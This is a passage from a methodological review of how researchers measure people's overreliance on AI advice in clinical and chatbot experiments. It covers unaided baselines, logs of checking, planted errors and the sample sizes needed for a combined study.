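| Did not check | 22 | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| Checked, missed the error | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Checked, found the error | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 40 | 15 | 23 | 10 |

The person checked 18 of the 40 cases (v = 45%) and found the error in 12 of those 18 (s = 67%). The three terms of the formula are 42.5%, 12.5% and 2.5%, which add up to the headline rate of 57.5%. Combining the routes with the initial judgements gives several smaller figures.

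| Estimate | Cases out of 40 | Rate | What the researcher has to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong under wrong advice | 23 | 57.5% | Final decisions |
| Wrong and unchecked | 17 | 42.5% | Final decisions and checks |
| Changed by the advice | 10 | 25% | Initial and final decisions |
| Changed without a check | 6 | 15% | Initial and final decisions, and checks |
| Changed after a check that missed the error | 3 | 7.5% | The same, and what the person found |
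| Changed against known evidence | 1 | 2.5% | The same, and what the person found |

Researchers need initial judgements as well as a log of checks to tell which errors the advice may have caused. A researcher with only the log would report that 42.5% of the cases were unchecked errors, and might blame the advice for all 17. In 11 of them, the person had already made the mistake before seeing the advice.

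The small figures are also less certain than the large ones. One case in 40 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.4% and 13%, so estimating how often people knowingly follow wrong advice would take far more than 40 cases. The control-room experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues did record all three routes, but it has the same problem because only one of its 88 students knowingly followed the wrong diagnosis.

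### Similar headline rates, very different baselines

Few published experiments report enough to fill in the whole formula, but several report enough to subtract the baseline. One of the most useful data sets comes from a dermatology experiment in which 109 physicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. They diagnosed the lesions first without AI, then at least two weeks later with an AI system that explained its verdicts. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) published the counts for all eight combinations of initial diagnosis, advice and final diagnosis in *Reply to*, a response to a critique of their group's work.

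The system was wrong in 296 of the 1,508 cases. The physicians' final diagnosis was wrong in 195 of those 296, but 150 of the diagnoses had been wrong before the physicians saw the advice. The table compares these results with those from the prescribing and mammography experiments. The prescribing figures leave out the interrupted scenarios, so they differ slightly from the percentages given earlier for the whole experiment.

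| Experiment | Wrong advice | Error rate with advice | Unaided error rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | False alert about a safe medicine | 66.7% | 7.9% | +58.8 points |
| Lyell and colleagues | No alert for a dangerous medicine | 77.1% | 47.1% | +30.0 points |
| Taib and colleagues | No mark on a cancer | 61% | 29% | +32 points |
| Taib and colleagues | Marks on a healthy breast | 61% | 79% | −18 points |
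| Wies and colleagues | Wrong diagnosis of a skin lesion | 65.9% | 50.7% | +15.2 points |

The error rates with advice are all between 61% and 77%, so these five results look similar by the usual measure of overreliance. But the differences from the baseline range from −18 to +59 points.

In the prescribing experiment, students made more omission errors than commission errors, but subtracting the errors they made without alerts reverses the order. Without alerts, they missed 113 of the 240 dangerous medicines, which is 61% of the 185 they missed when the alert failed to appear. They rarely left out a safe medicine unless there was a false alert. Measured against this baseline, false alerts increased errors about twice as much as missing alerts did.

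The mammography readers were wrong equally often about cancers the AI missed and healthy women it falsely marked. For the missed cancers, the error rate without the AI was 48% of the rate with it, so about half of the misses might have happened anyway. For the falsely marked women, readers made fewer mistakes with the AI than without it, so a headline rate of 61% would misrepresent how the AI affected their decisions.

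The figure of one half is approximate because it compares two medians, and the median reader without AI may not be the median reader with it. It is also closer to an upper limit than a central estimate. A reader who missed four cancers alone and eight with the AI may not have missed the same four both times. If they found one of those four when using the AI, five of their eight misses were new.

Some of the difference may come from a general reluctance to recall anyone in the second session. Recalls of the falsely marked women fell by 18 points. If the same reluctance applied to the cancers, only 14 of the 32 points would be due to the missing marks. This correction is crude, since a change in caution need not affect both rates equally and the marks probably had some effect of their own.

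### The baseline has to come from the same cases

AI systems tend to fail on cases that people also find hard. In the dermatology experiment, the physicians' unaided error rate was 30% on lesions that the AI diagnosed correctly and 51% on those it got wrong, so their mistakes clearly overlapped with the AI's. Wies and colleagues describe the correctness of the two as independent, which is true only in the sense that the physicians had not yet seen the advice.

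Physicians given wrong advice made errors in 66% of cases. Subtracting the overall unaided error rate of 34% would suggest that wrong advice added 32 percentage points. The right baseline is the unaided error rate on the cases where the system was wrong, which was 51%, so the increase was 15 points. Hospitals could easily use the wrong baseline, because they are more likely to know how accurate their doctors are in general than how accurate they are on the cases where a particular system fails.

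The baseline also changes the comparison between skilled and less skilled physicians. Wies and colleagues give separate counts for the 15 most accurate physicians and the 20 least accurate.

| When the AI was wrong | Most accurate 15 | Least accurate 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without advice | 13 of 39 (33%) | 41 of 65 (63%) |
| Wrong with advice | 24 of 39 (62%) | 43 of 65 (66%) |
| Gave up a right diagnosis | 12 of 26 (46%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |

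The AI's errors raised the error rate by 28 percentage points among the best physicians but by only three among the worst, who made fewer correct diagnoses without advice. With advice, the two groups were wrong about equally often, so that error rate alone would make them look equally susceptible to the AI's errors.

This does not establish that skill makes people more suggestible. The numbers are small, and the researchers appear to have chosen the groups by their unaided accuracy on these same lesions. The best group's first diagnoses therefore probably included some lucky guesses, and the worst group's some unlucky ones. Even without advice, the best group would have done somewhat worse on a second reading and the worst group somewhat better.

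Some of the physicians' 64 switches from a right to a wrong diagnosis across the whole experiment were the same kind of noise. Even when the AI agreed with a correct diagnosis, physicians changed it to a wrong one in 58 of 853 cases (6.8%). Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations may have put them off, but people also give different answers when asked two weeks apart. If physicians switched at the same rate regardless of what the AI recommended, about ten of the 64 switches would have happened anyway. The true number is probably higher, because the lesions were harder than those in the 853 cases and because the AI's agreement should have made those 853 diagnoses more stable.

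### How many of the errors followed a check?

With the prescribing log, errors can be split by whether the student had opened the relevant drug reference. The log doesn't show what students took from the page, so the last two terms of the formula can't be estimated separately.

| | False alert | Missing alert |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 227 | 240 |
| Errors without opening the reference | 96 (42.3%) | 168 (70.0%) |
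| Errors after opening the reference | 51 (22.5%) | 17 (7.1%) |
| All errors | 147 (64.8%) | 185 (77.1%) |

The percentages are shares of all scenarios in each column, except that the false-alert column leaves out the 13 scenarios in which the alert never appeared. Students who had not opened the reference made 65% of the errors after a false alert and 91% of the errors after a missing alert. If "overreliance" means accepting a false alert without checking it, the rate is 42%, not 65%.

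Subtracting the baseline hardly changes the figure for false alerts. Students left out the safe medicine in 19 of 240 scenarios with no alerts. If they had left it out from the start in about 13 of those, as seems to have happened in the other condition, only about six errors remain to subtract. Even if all six belonged to the unchecked group, students would still have made an unchecked error because of the alert in about 40% of the scenarios.

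For missing alerts, the baseline is large, and the control scenarios suggest something that the split by route does not show: a missing alert did more harm than just stopping some students from opening the dangerous medicine's entry. If that were the only harm, students who would not have opened the entry anyway should have done as well as they did without alerts. In the control scenarios, which had no alerts, students avoided the medicine in 54 of the 127 scenarios where they left its entry unopened. When the alert was missing, they avoided it in only 35 of the 203 such scenarios.

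At least 19 of the 72 extra errors must therefore have another source, assuming that no one opened the page because an alert was missing. Students who believed the system was checking for them may also have stopped comparing the prescription with what they remembered from pharmacology, and the false alert in the same scenario may have distracted them. The gap between 54 and 35 is only modestly larger than chance would produce, but it is a reason not to equate opening a reference with thinking about a prescription.

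### How separation can raise the estimate

People who accept correct advice without checking it get the right answer, so researchers who score outcomes count this as a success. With correct alerts, students avoided the dangerous medicine in 220 of 240 scenarios, and in 122 of those they had not opened the medicine's entry. Some of them knew the medicine, and a few may have left it out before any alert appeared. The rest accepted the alert unchecked, like the 96 students who accepted a false alert, but got the right answer because their alert happened to be correct.

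The students couldn't tell a false alert from a correct one before checking, so they had little basis for treating the two differently. They left the reference closed for 56% of the correct alerts and 51% of the false ones. Overall, they acted on an alert without opening the reference in about 218 of 467 scenarios, or 47%. A count of wrong answers includes only 96 of these. The other 122 indicate how vulnerable the students were to future system errors.

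*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two ways of grading reliance. Under outcome-graded reliance, accepting advice is appropriate if the advice turns out to be right. Under strategy-graded reliance, it is appropriate if the system could be expected to do better than the person. The paper objects to outcome grading because the same behaviour can be right one day and wrong the next. Strategy grading avoids that problem, but the 122 acceptances would not necessarily be inappropriate under it, since skipping a check can be reasonable when errors are rare. A rate of unchecked acceptance measures people's exposure to the system's errors, and calling that exposure a mistake requires a separate argument.

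The difference matters most when researchers compare interfaces. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right in 75% of trials, and people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. Suppose a new interface made people accept ten more recommendations in every hundred without checking them. If the AI were right about 75% of those too, people would gain about 7.5 right answers and lose 2.5. Accuracy would rise by five percentage points, but people would be more exposed to the AI's errors. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* avoids this problem by treating overreliance as a move from verifying answers to accepting them unchecked, whatever the result.

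Wrong advice can also do harm by agreeing with a mistake. In 13 of the 40 cases, the advice confirmed a wrong answer and the person kept it. The 25% estimate is calculated as if the advice did no harm in any of these cases. Von Felten and colleagues are right that nobody can infer reliance from one such case, but a comparison group that answers twice without advice could reveal the effect across many cases.

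Suppose this group corrected five of 15 wrong answers on the second attempt and changed two of 25 right answers to wrong ones. It would finish with 12 wrong answers, compared with 23 for the person who saw the advice. The advice would then account for 11 errors, or 27.5% of the cases: eight of the ten switches, plus three corrections it prevented. Comparing the person's final answers with their first answers gives only eight additional errors, or 20%.

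Some evidence suggests that agreement has this effect. When the AI in the dermatology experiment confirmed a wrong diagnosis, physicians corrected it in 19 of 150 cases (13%). When the AI contradicted a wrong diagnosis, they corrected it in 199 of 359 (55%). The number they would have corrected on a second reading without advice is unknown. If they would have corrected 30% of the 150, the AI's agreement prevented about 26 corrections, a sizeable addition to the 64 right diagnoses that physicians gave up.

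*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect among 28 pathology experts, who estimated tumour cells first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI model's prediction. When the expert's first estimate and the prediction were close together and wrong in the same direction, the prediction had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate and the first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the two were more than 15 points apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47 respectively. Experts were also more confident when the AI agreed with them (3.87 on a five-point scale) than when it didn't (3.24).

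This fits the idea that experts are less likely to correct a mistake when the AI agrees with it, but the analysis can't show how often agreement prevents a correction, because Rosbach and colleagues included only cases in which the final estimate was still wrong. It is also hard to estimate separate weights for two numbers that lie close together. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of ear infections by Rosenbacke in which almost no physician revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. Such cases made up two-thirds of all errors in that study and about a third (131 of 413) in the dermatology experiment, so the size of the problem evidently varies a good deal.

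### Would more checking have prevented the errors?

Making every student open the reference would have prevented only about 29% of the false-alert errors, even on the generous assumption that opening it explained the whole gap between the two error rates (46% with the reference opened, 83% without). Students made 96 errors, 65% of the total, with the reference closed. On that assumption, opening it would have prevented about 43 of these, and the other 53 would have become errors after a check. The split by route therefore doesn't show how many errors were caused by not checking.

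Even the 43 is uncertain, because students chose whether to check. If the more careful students checked more, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of checking. But if students tended to check the medicines they knew least about, the checked cases would be harder, and the comparison would understate the benefit.

One result from Lyell and colleagues suggests that diligence is not the whole explanation. Among the scenarios in which students opened a reference, differences between students accounted for only 23% of the variation in the share of time they spent reading, and most of the variation was between scenarios completed by the same student. Comparing each student's checked and unchecked scenarios could therefore be informative, because it would remove stable differences in care and knowledge. It would not remove differences between the cases, since a student may have had a good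 reason to look up one medicine and not another.

To identify the effect of checking, researchers would have to randomly vary how easy it is to check, or whether checking is possible at all. Suppose that half of the students could open the reference with one click and the other half had to search for it in a separate program. If 70% of the first group opened it and 50% made the error, compared with 30% and 62% of the second group, checking would be 40 percentage points higher in the first group and errors 12 points lower. Dividing 12 by 40 gives an average reduction of 30 percentage points in the chance of error among students who checked only because the link made it easier.

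That estimate would apply only to students who check when it takes little effort but not when it takes more. It also assumes that the link affects errors only by getting students to open the page. A prominent link beside an alert might make a student doubt the alert without opening the page, and the calculation would then wrongly attribute the effect of that doubt to the page. Removing the reference for a randomly chosen group would measure the value of having it available, but those students might compensate by thinking harder about each prescription.

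Some experiments have come close to this design but did not record all the data it needs. Blanchard and colleagues describe a large experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered questions with the help of a language model. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while source citations, which make an answer easier to check, reduced reliance on wrong answers. To attribute that reduction to checking, we would need to know whether the people who resisted the wrong answers had opened the sources, because citations might also have changed how an answer looked to people who never clicked on them.

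For half of the images, the pathology experts had a ten-second timer, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds, which made a second look harder. Their average reliance score, which runs from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its estimate, rose from 0.49 to 0.55. That could mean that people rely on advice more when checking is difficult. However, the score rises whenever an expert's two estimates differ, even if the AI didn't cause the difference, and hurried estimates probably differ more. The timer may also have changed how well the experts read the images, not just how long they looked at them.

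Randomising access to the evidence would still not explain why some checks fail. If most students who open a page misread it, the page needs to change, and researchers would have to randomise its layout or length among people who all open it. The 51 students' decisions that went wrong after opening the reference suggest that this would be worth testing alongside the time and effort of checking.

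## Which clinical measures can be reused, and how would a study of chatbots combine them?

Researchers can reuse most of the clinical and control-room measures to study chatbots, but each needs adapting. A prescribing alert contains one claim about one medicine, and the doctor knows where to check it, whereas a chatbot's answer can contain a dozen claims that the user might check on any website, in a book or not at all.

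| Measure | What it captures | What it requires | What goes wrong with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference access | Attempted verification | A log of visits to a known source | People check on other sites, on their phones or from memory |
| Share of time on references | Effort spent on verification | Opening and closing times for each page | Typing questions and waiting for answers lengthens the task and lowers the share |
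| Share of necessary evidence opened | Completeness of verification | A list, made in advance, of the evidence that settles each case | Nobody can list every page that would settle an open question |
| Recall probe | Successful verification | Questions straight after the decision | It works about once per person, and there are many claims to ask about |
| Gaze | Where people looked for evidence | An eye tracker and a stable layout | Text scrolls, and reading a claim looks much like checking it |
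| Unaided arm | Baseline for reliance | Comparable people doing the same cases | An ordinary web search may return an AI summary |
| Planted wrong advice | Overreliance | Known right answers | A live chatbot may correct itself when questioned |
| Initial judgement | Reliance in each case | An answer recorded before the advice | People often ask because they have no answer yet |

A conversation may also have no single moment when the user decides. Pyae points out that people in classic reliance studies accept or override one recommendation, whereas chatbot users rephrase their questions, refine the answers and combine parts of different ones.

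### Scoring answers that are partly right

If a chatbot gives five correct facts about a drug and one wrong dose, a careful user keeps the facts and rejects the dose. An agreement rate for the whole answer can't record that. *Is That Clear?* (2026) partly solves this by having participants select paragraphs of each answer and optionally write a request. They also rate how confident they would be in using the answer unchanged. Of the experiment's 540 answers, 360 violated one of the task's constraints. However, the paper treats anyone who doesn't write a request as having failed to report an error, so it counts someone who noticed the fault but didn't write a request the same as someone who missed it.

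Another approach is to count planted errors one by one. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people a chatbot instructed to make particular mistakes. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's version of the article contained 11 altered facts, and its travel advice drew on 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices. For these two tasks, the study measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the person's final text.

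That score has two weaknesses. Someone who corrects eight of the 11 altered facts gets the same score as someone whose two-sentence summary happens to omit eight of them. And the chatbot gave false travel details only when a participant asked about the relevant topic, so dividing by 20 gives people credit for resisting errors they never saw. It would be better to record whether each error appeared on the person's screen and, if it did, whether they repeated, corrected or omitted it.

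Each person also did one ranking without the chatbot as a baseline. But Liu and colleagues rescaled the difference between performance with and without the chatbot so that the lowest value became 0 and the highest became 1. Someone who did equally well both ways could therefore score well above 0.

### Recording checks without a fixed list of evidence

In the control room, researchers knew which readings would settle each diagnosis. With a chatbot, they can either supply a few sources and log who opens them, or let people look anywhere and log the pages they visit. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) takes the second approach, using a browser extension to record the address of every page participants visit during the task. Participants are allowed to use search engines or other chatbots, and can delete addresses from the log. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) uses interaction logs to separate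 people who follow the chatbot's own links from people who search independently, and also asks them which sources they used. The distinction is useful because the chatbot's links may support its mistake.

Participants who search the web to check a chatbot's answer may see more AI-generated text. In a pilot for *The Decision to Verify*, the search button led to a search engine without AI summaries, but participants switched to Google. The researchers then sent them to Google's "web" tab, which omits the summary. Otherwise, a log could show that someone had checked the chatbot's answer when they had only read another language model's answer to the same question.

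Browser logs don't record what people look up on a phone or already know, and asking people how often they check is a poor substitute. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 14 people said they always verified chatbot answers, 39 said they never did, and the other 94.7% said they sometimes did. These figures imply about 1,000 respondents, of whom 1.4% said they always checked. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always checked. The samples and questions differed, but a measure that can range from 1% to 38% is weak evidence of how people behave.

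### Doubting the chatbot and asking it again

Liu and colleagues logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, tab switches and pauses of more than three seconds. They cut each person's log into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar windows. Of the 154 groups, 18 were associated with clearly high or low overreliance and passed tests on held-out data.

In the trip-planning task, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. In the ranking task, people with high overreliance went back to the chatbot for each item, while those with low overreliance read its answer and then finished the ranking alone.

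In the ranking task, nine people paused for a long time, typed and deleted text in the chatbot window, and ended up with high overreliance. Some participants described arguing with the chatbot, and one wrote that "it convinced me". Liu and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to defend its ranking. These people apparently doubted the answer but consulted only more output from the same system, which isn't verification as defined here. A researcher who counted follow-up questions as checks would have classed them as careful.

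But the log isn't enough to confirm this sequence for any particular error. Every window is assigned the person's score for the whole task, so a pause could have come before an item on which the chatbot did no harm. The log also recorded tab changes but not what people read in the other tabs. Liu and colleagues add that the 15-minute limit may have encouraged quick acceptance regardless of what people thought of the chatbot.

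They had considered asking people to think aloud. In their pilot, unsupervised participants stopped talking, and supervised ones found the task more demanding. The method may suit small studies with an interviewer present, but it is hard to use in an online experiment.

### Who opened the sources?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that source citations reduced reliance on wrong answers. They also recorded who opened the sources. Each of their 308 participants answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta, which was wrong on half of them. Half of Theta's answers came with three sources that participants could open, but the researchers asked participants not to search the internet themselves.

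| When Theta was wrong | Cases | Participant answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No sources shown | 616 | 19.5% |
| Sources shown, none opened | 462 | 24.2% |
| Sources shown, at least one opened | 154 | 37.0% |

With sources on screen, participants were right despite a wrong AI answer in about 169 cases, and in most of those (112) they hadn't opened a source. Opening a source also didn't indicate that they had spotted something odd, because they did it about as often for right answers (164 cases) as for wrong ones (154).

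Opening a source also failed more often than it worked. In 97 of the 154 cases, the participant looked at a source and still gave the wrong answer. Some may have misread the page. Others may have opened one that didn't settle the question, since Kim and colleagues picked three sources at random from the five to ten a search tool returned. They found the sources generally accurate and relevant but did not establish which ones a person had to read to be sure, so we can't tell participants who misread the necessary sources from those who never opened them.

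Because Kim and colleagues assigned sources at random, their data allow a rough estimate of the effect of clicking on them. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, showing sources raised people's accuracy by about eight percentage points, and people clicked in 25% of cases. If the sources helped only those who opened them, clicking raised the chance of a right answer by about 32 points. This would mean that the people who clicked would have been right only 5% of the time without clicking, compared with 24% for those who didn't click. People may click when they know least, or the links may have affected people who never opened them. The estimate is too imprecise to tell which, since the gain per click could be anywhere from about 13 to 51 points even if every answer were independent.

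The choice of questions in Kim and colleagues' study exaggerates overreliance. To stop people from answering from memory, they used only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. When Theta gave only an answer, participants agreed with it more often when it was wrong (78%) than when it was right (67%). Since more than half of people would have answered incorrectly without Theta, it can account for less than 28 of the 78 percentage points.

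Some participants caught errors without outside evidence. Theta claimed, for example, that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When an explanation contradicted itself, 70% of participants agreed with the wrong answer, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. Still, the comparison suggests that people can evaluate a chatbot's answer by reading it closely, and a log of sources would not show this kind of checking.

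### Better reliance without a record of checking

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested three ways of making people rely on a language model more appropriately. Its 400 participants answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, a law school admissions test, and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They answered alone, saw the model's advice and answered again. Depending on the group, the advice came with a reminder to verify it, with its uncertain words highlighted, with the answer implied but not stated, or with nothing added. On the LSAT questions, the acceptance rates give these values for discrimination:

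| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting mostly made people more cautious, while the reminder appears to have made them better judges of the advice. This is surprising because ChatGPT's disclaimer, a similar warning, did not help the medical students who saw it. The improvement may not be reliable, since each person answered only two LSAT questions, the effect was barely significant (p = 0.04), and it didn't recur with the jars. The reminder also told people to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to consult other resources. They could still have reread the question more carefully, but they spent little more time on the advice than the group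 that saw no reminder.

On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they had made the right choice. Low final confidence would therefore also have been a misleading sign of scepticism.

In the jar task, as in many chatbot tasks, people can follow advice partway. When plain advice was no better than their own first estimate, people moved at least slightly towards it 85% of the time, more than halfway 61% of the time, and all or almost all the way 32% of the time. Any of these figures could be used as the overreliance rate, so researchers should choose the threshold before they see the data.

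### What the physician trial recorded

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that comes closer to clinical use. The 44 physicians, who had completed an AI literacy programme, had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional resources. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

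| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages appear to cover all six cases, and both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the errors lowered the accuracy of the top diagnosis only in the cases where they occurred, the drop in those cases was about 37 points. The effect on people who read the advice was probably larger, because NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

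The trial therefore recorded exposure to the advice and the quality of the final answers. It can't isolate overreliance, because it had no group without ChatGPT and no initial diagnoses. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), lists two outcomes, but both are scores on the answers and neither measures trust or verification.

The answers may still contain some evidence about how physicians went wrong, because physicians had to list the findings for and against each diagnosis they considered. A physician who adopted ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis but listed the finding that ruled it out had at least noticed the contrary evidence, while one who left the finding out may have missed it. The graders included the points for these findings in the total score, but reporting them separately would give a rough version of the recall probe without collecting more data.

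A later trial with a similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. All 72 physicians saw ChatGPT's recommendations, and half also saw its benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation from three other language models. Adding this information raised the reasoning score by 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A red light may have made physicians look at the evidence again, or they may simply have followed the light, shifting their reliance from one AI system to three others. A score for the final answer can't distinguish between these explanations.

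### One study that records every step

Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring scepticism, attempted verification, successful verification and reliance separately. A single experiment could measure all four by having medical students or junior doctors answer 20 questions about medicines.

1. **Prepare the evidence.** Pharmacists write questions with one right decision each and mark the passages in a drug reference that settle them. Researchers then write two chatbot answers to each question, identical except for one wrong claim that would change the decision.
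2. **Create an unaided arm.** A random third of participants answer the same questions with the drug reference and a web search that shows no AI summaries. The rest also see the chatbot's answers.
3. **Plant errors at a stated rate.** The chatbot is wrong on two questions out of 20, one of them the last, and researchers tell participants that about one answer in ten is wrong. Different people get the wrong answers on different questions, so that no question is always paired with bad advice.
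4. **Vary the cost of checking.** For a random half of the chatbot group, a link opens the relevant passage. The other half have to search the reference for it.
5. **Log the sources.** The browser records every page and how long it stays open. Participants put their phones away.
6. **Ask some people about doubt.** A random half of the chatbot group rate the chance that the answer is wrong on a random quarter of the questions, before they decide. The other half never see this question.
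7. **Probe recall once.** After the last decision, the screen goes blank and participants report what they looked up, what it said about the crucial claim, and why they decided as they did.

Each comparison then answers a different question.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong chatbot answers against the same questions unaided | How many errors did the wrong answers cause? |
| Right chatbot answers against the same questions unaided | How many errors did the right answers prevent? |
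| Direct link against searching, when the chatbot is wrong | Does easier checking prevent errors? |
| Doubt ratings for wrong answers against right ones | Can people tell which answers are likely to be wrong? |
| People asked about doubt against people never asked | Does the question change checking or decisions? |
| Recall after a wrong final decision, by pages opened | Did people skip the evidence, misread it or override it? |

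The choice of baseline in the second step can affect how helpful a chatbot appears. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios, some with a language model and others with whatever resources they normally used. The models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did no better than the comparison group. A control group with no resources would probably have made the chatbots look more helpful.

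Fixed answers ensure that everyone sees the same errors, but participants can't converse with the chatbot. The study would miss people like Liu and colleagues' nine participants, who may have accepted an answer because of the chatbot's replies to their objections. Researchers could add a group with a live chatbot, but they would have less control over what each person reads.

The design also doesn't randomise how much people doubt the chatbot. If people who rate an answer as doubtful check it more often, the doubt may have caused the check, or both may come from knowing little about the drug. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell a randomly chosen group which types of question the chatbot tends to get wrong.

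### How many people would it need?

Estimating the share of errors that arises by each route takes far more errors than most experiments produce. In the life-support simulation, 11 of 88 students accepted the final wrong diagnosis, and six of the 11 had not opened all the necessary evidence. That is 55%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 79% (or from 23% to 83% by a more conservative method). Incomplete checks could therefore account for anywhere from about a quarter to about three-quarters of such errors. The one student who knowingly followed the wrong diagnosis accounts for 9% of the errors, with an interval from 2% to 38%.

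To estimate a share near one half to within ten percentage points, a researcher needs about 96 errors. The recall probe works about once per person, so if one person in eight makes the error, as in the simulation, the study needs 768 people. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 73% of wrong answers with sources led to a wrong decision. At that rate, about 130 people would be enough.

Testing whether easier checking prevents errors takes more participants. In the earlier example, 50% of people made an error when a link opened the reference and 62% when they had to search for it. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 265 decisions under each condition. Because one person's decisions resemble each other, showing someone a second wrong answer adds less information than showing one to a new person. If each person saw two wrong answers and their decisions had a modest correlation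 of 0.2, the chatbot group would need about 320 people, and the whole study about 480. If the link made only half as much difference, the chatbot group would need about 1,300.

With 320 people and those error rates, the last question would yield about 180 errors, enough to estimate the main routes to within about seven percentage points. The study would be large by clinical standards, with more than seven times as many people in the chatbot group as the trial had physicians. Medical students are easier to recruit than physicians, and several universities could run the same software.

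Even this study could miss a small change in checking caused by asking people about their doubts, because people differ greatly in how often they check. When sources were available, 189 of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants never opened one, while 45 opened at least one on every question. If medical students varied as much, a study with 160 people in each half of the chatbot group could detect a change in checking of about 12 percentage points. Detecting a change of five points would take about 900 people in each half.

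### How measurement changes what people do

An initial judgement is the most direct way to identify reliance in a single case, but it forces people to think before they see the advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* required one partly to make people think first, because online workers with no stake in the task might otherwise have accepted all the advice. It acknowledges that many real users will skip this step. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, reading the task closely before turning to the chatbot was typical of people with low overreliance and never appeared in the groups with high overreliance. Requiring an initial judgement may therefore make everyone work in a way that only careful users normally do.

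Payment can also distort the measures. Participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* could earn one bonus for their first answer and another for their second. Someone who was unsure could give two different answers to improve their chance of winning at least one bonus, and the formulas would count some of those changes as reliance on the advice.

The combined study avoids both problems by estimating reliance from the unaided arm. To find out how much an initial judgement changes behaviour, researchers could add a group who must answer before they see the chatbot's reply. If that group made fewer errors than the main chatbot group when the advice was wrong, the difference would measure how much answering first protects against wrong advice.

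Frequent planted errors are harder to avoid. Chatbot advice was wrong half the time in Kim and colleagues' experiment and in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, and in half of the cases for one group in the physician trial. People who check such a system soon find a mistake and have good reason to keep checking, whereas people who never check may not learn that it makes mistakes. A high error rate could therefore exaggerate both the difference between careful and careless users and how much people would check a more accurate chatbot.

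If the chatbot were wrong at a realistic rate, such as once in 50 answers, each participant would have to answer 50 questions to produce one decision under wrong advice. The Berlin researchers dealt with this by placing a single wrong diagnosis at the end of a run of correct ones. Another option is to randomly assign people to a chatbot that is wrong on either 5% or 50% of questions, then compare how the two groups handle the same wrong answer at the end. If the groups handle it similarly, researchers can use the higher rate and recruit fewer people.

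Telling participants the error rate has a drawback, because it also works as a warning. But if participants don't know the rate, they can't judge whether checking is worth the effort, and a researcher can't judge whether their decision was a mistake. Including a small group who aren't told the rate would show how much telling people affects their behaviour.

Even small features of the software can change the results. In *Is That Clear?*, participants had to wait 20 seconds before they could confirm that they had read an answer, so they couldn't accept one faster than that. The search button in *The Decision to Verify* made checking easier to log, but the researchers also intended it to encourage fact-checking. A chatbot on a hospital computer may have no such button, so the study should include one only if the hospital's chatbot would have one.
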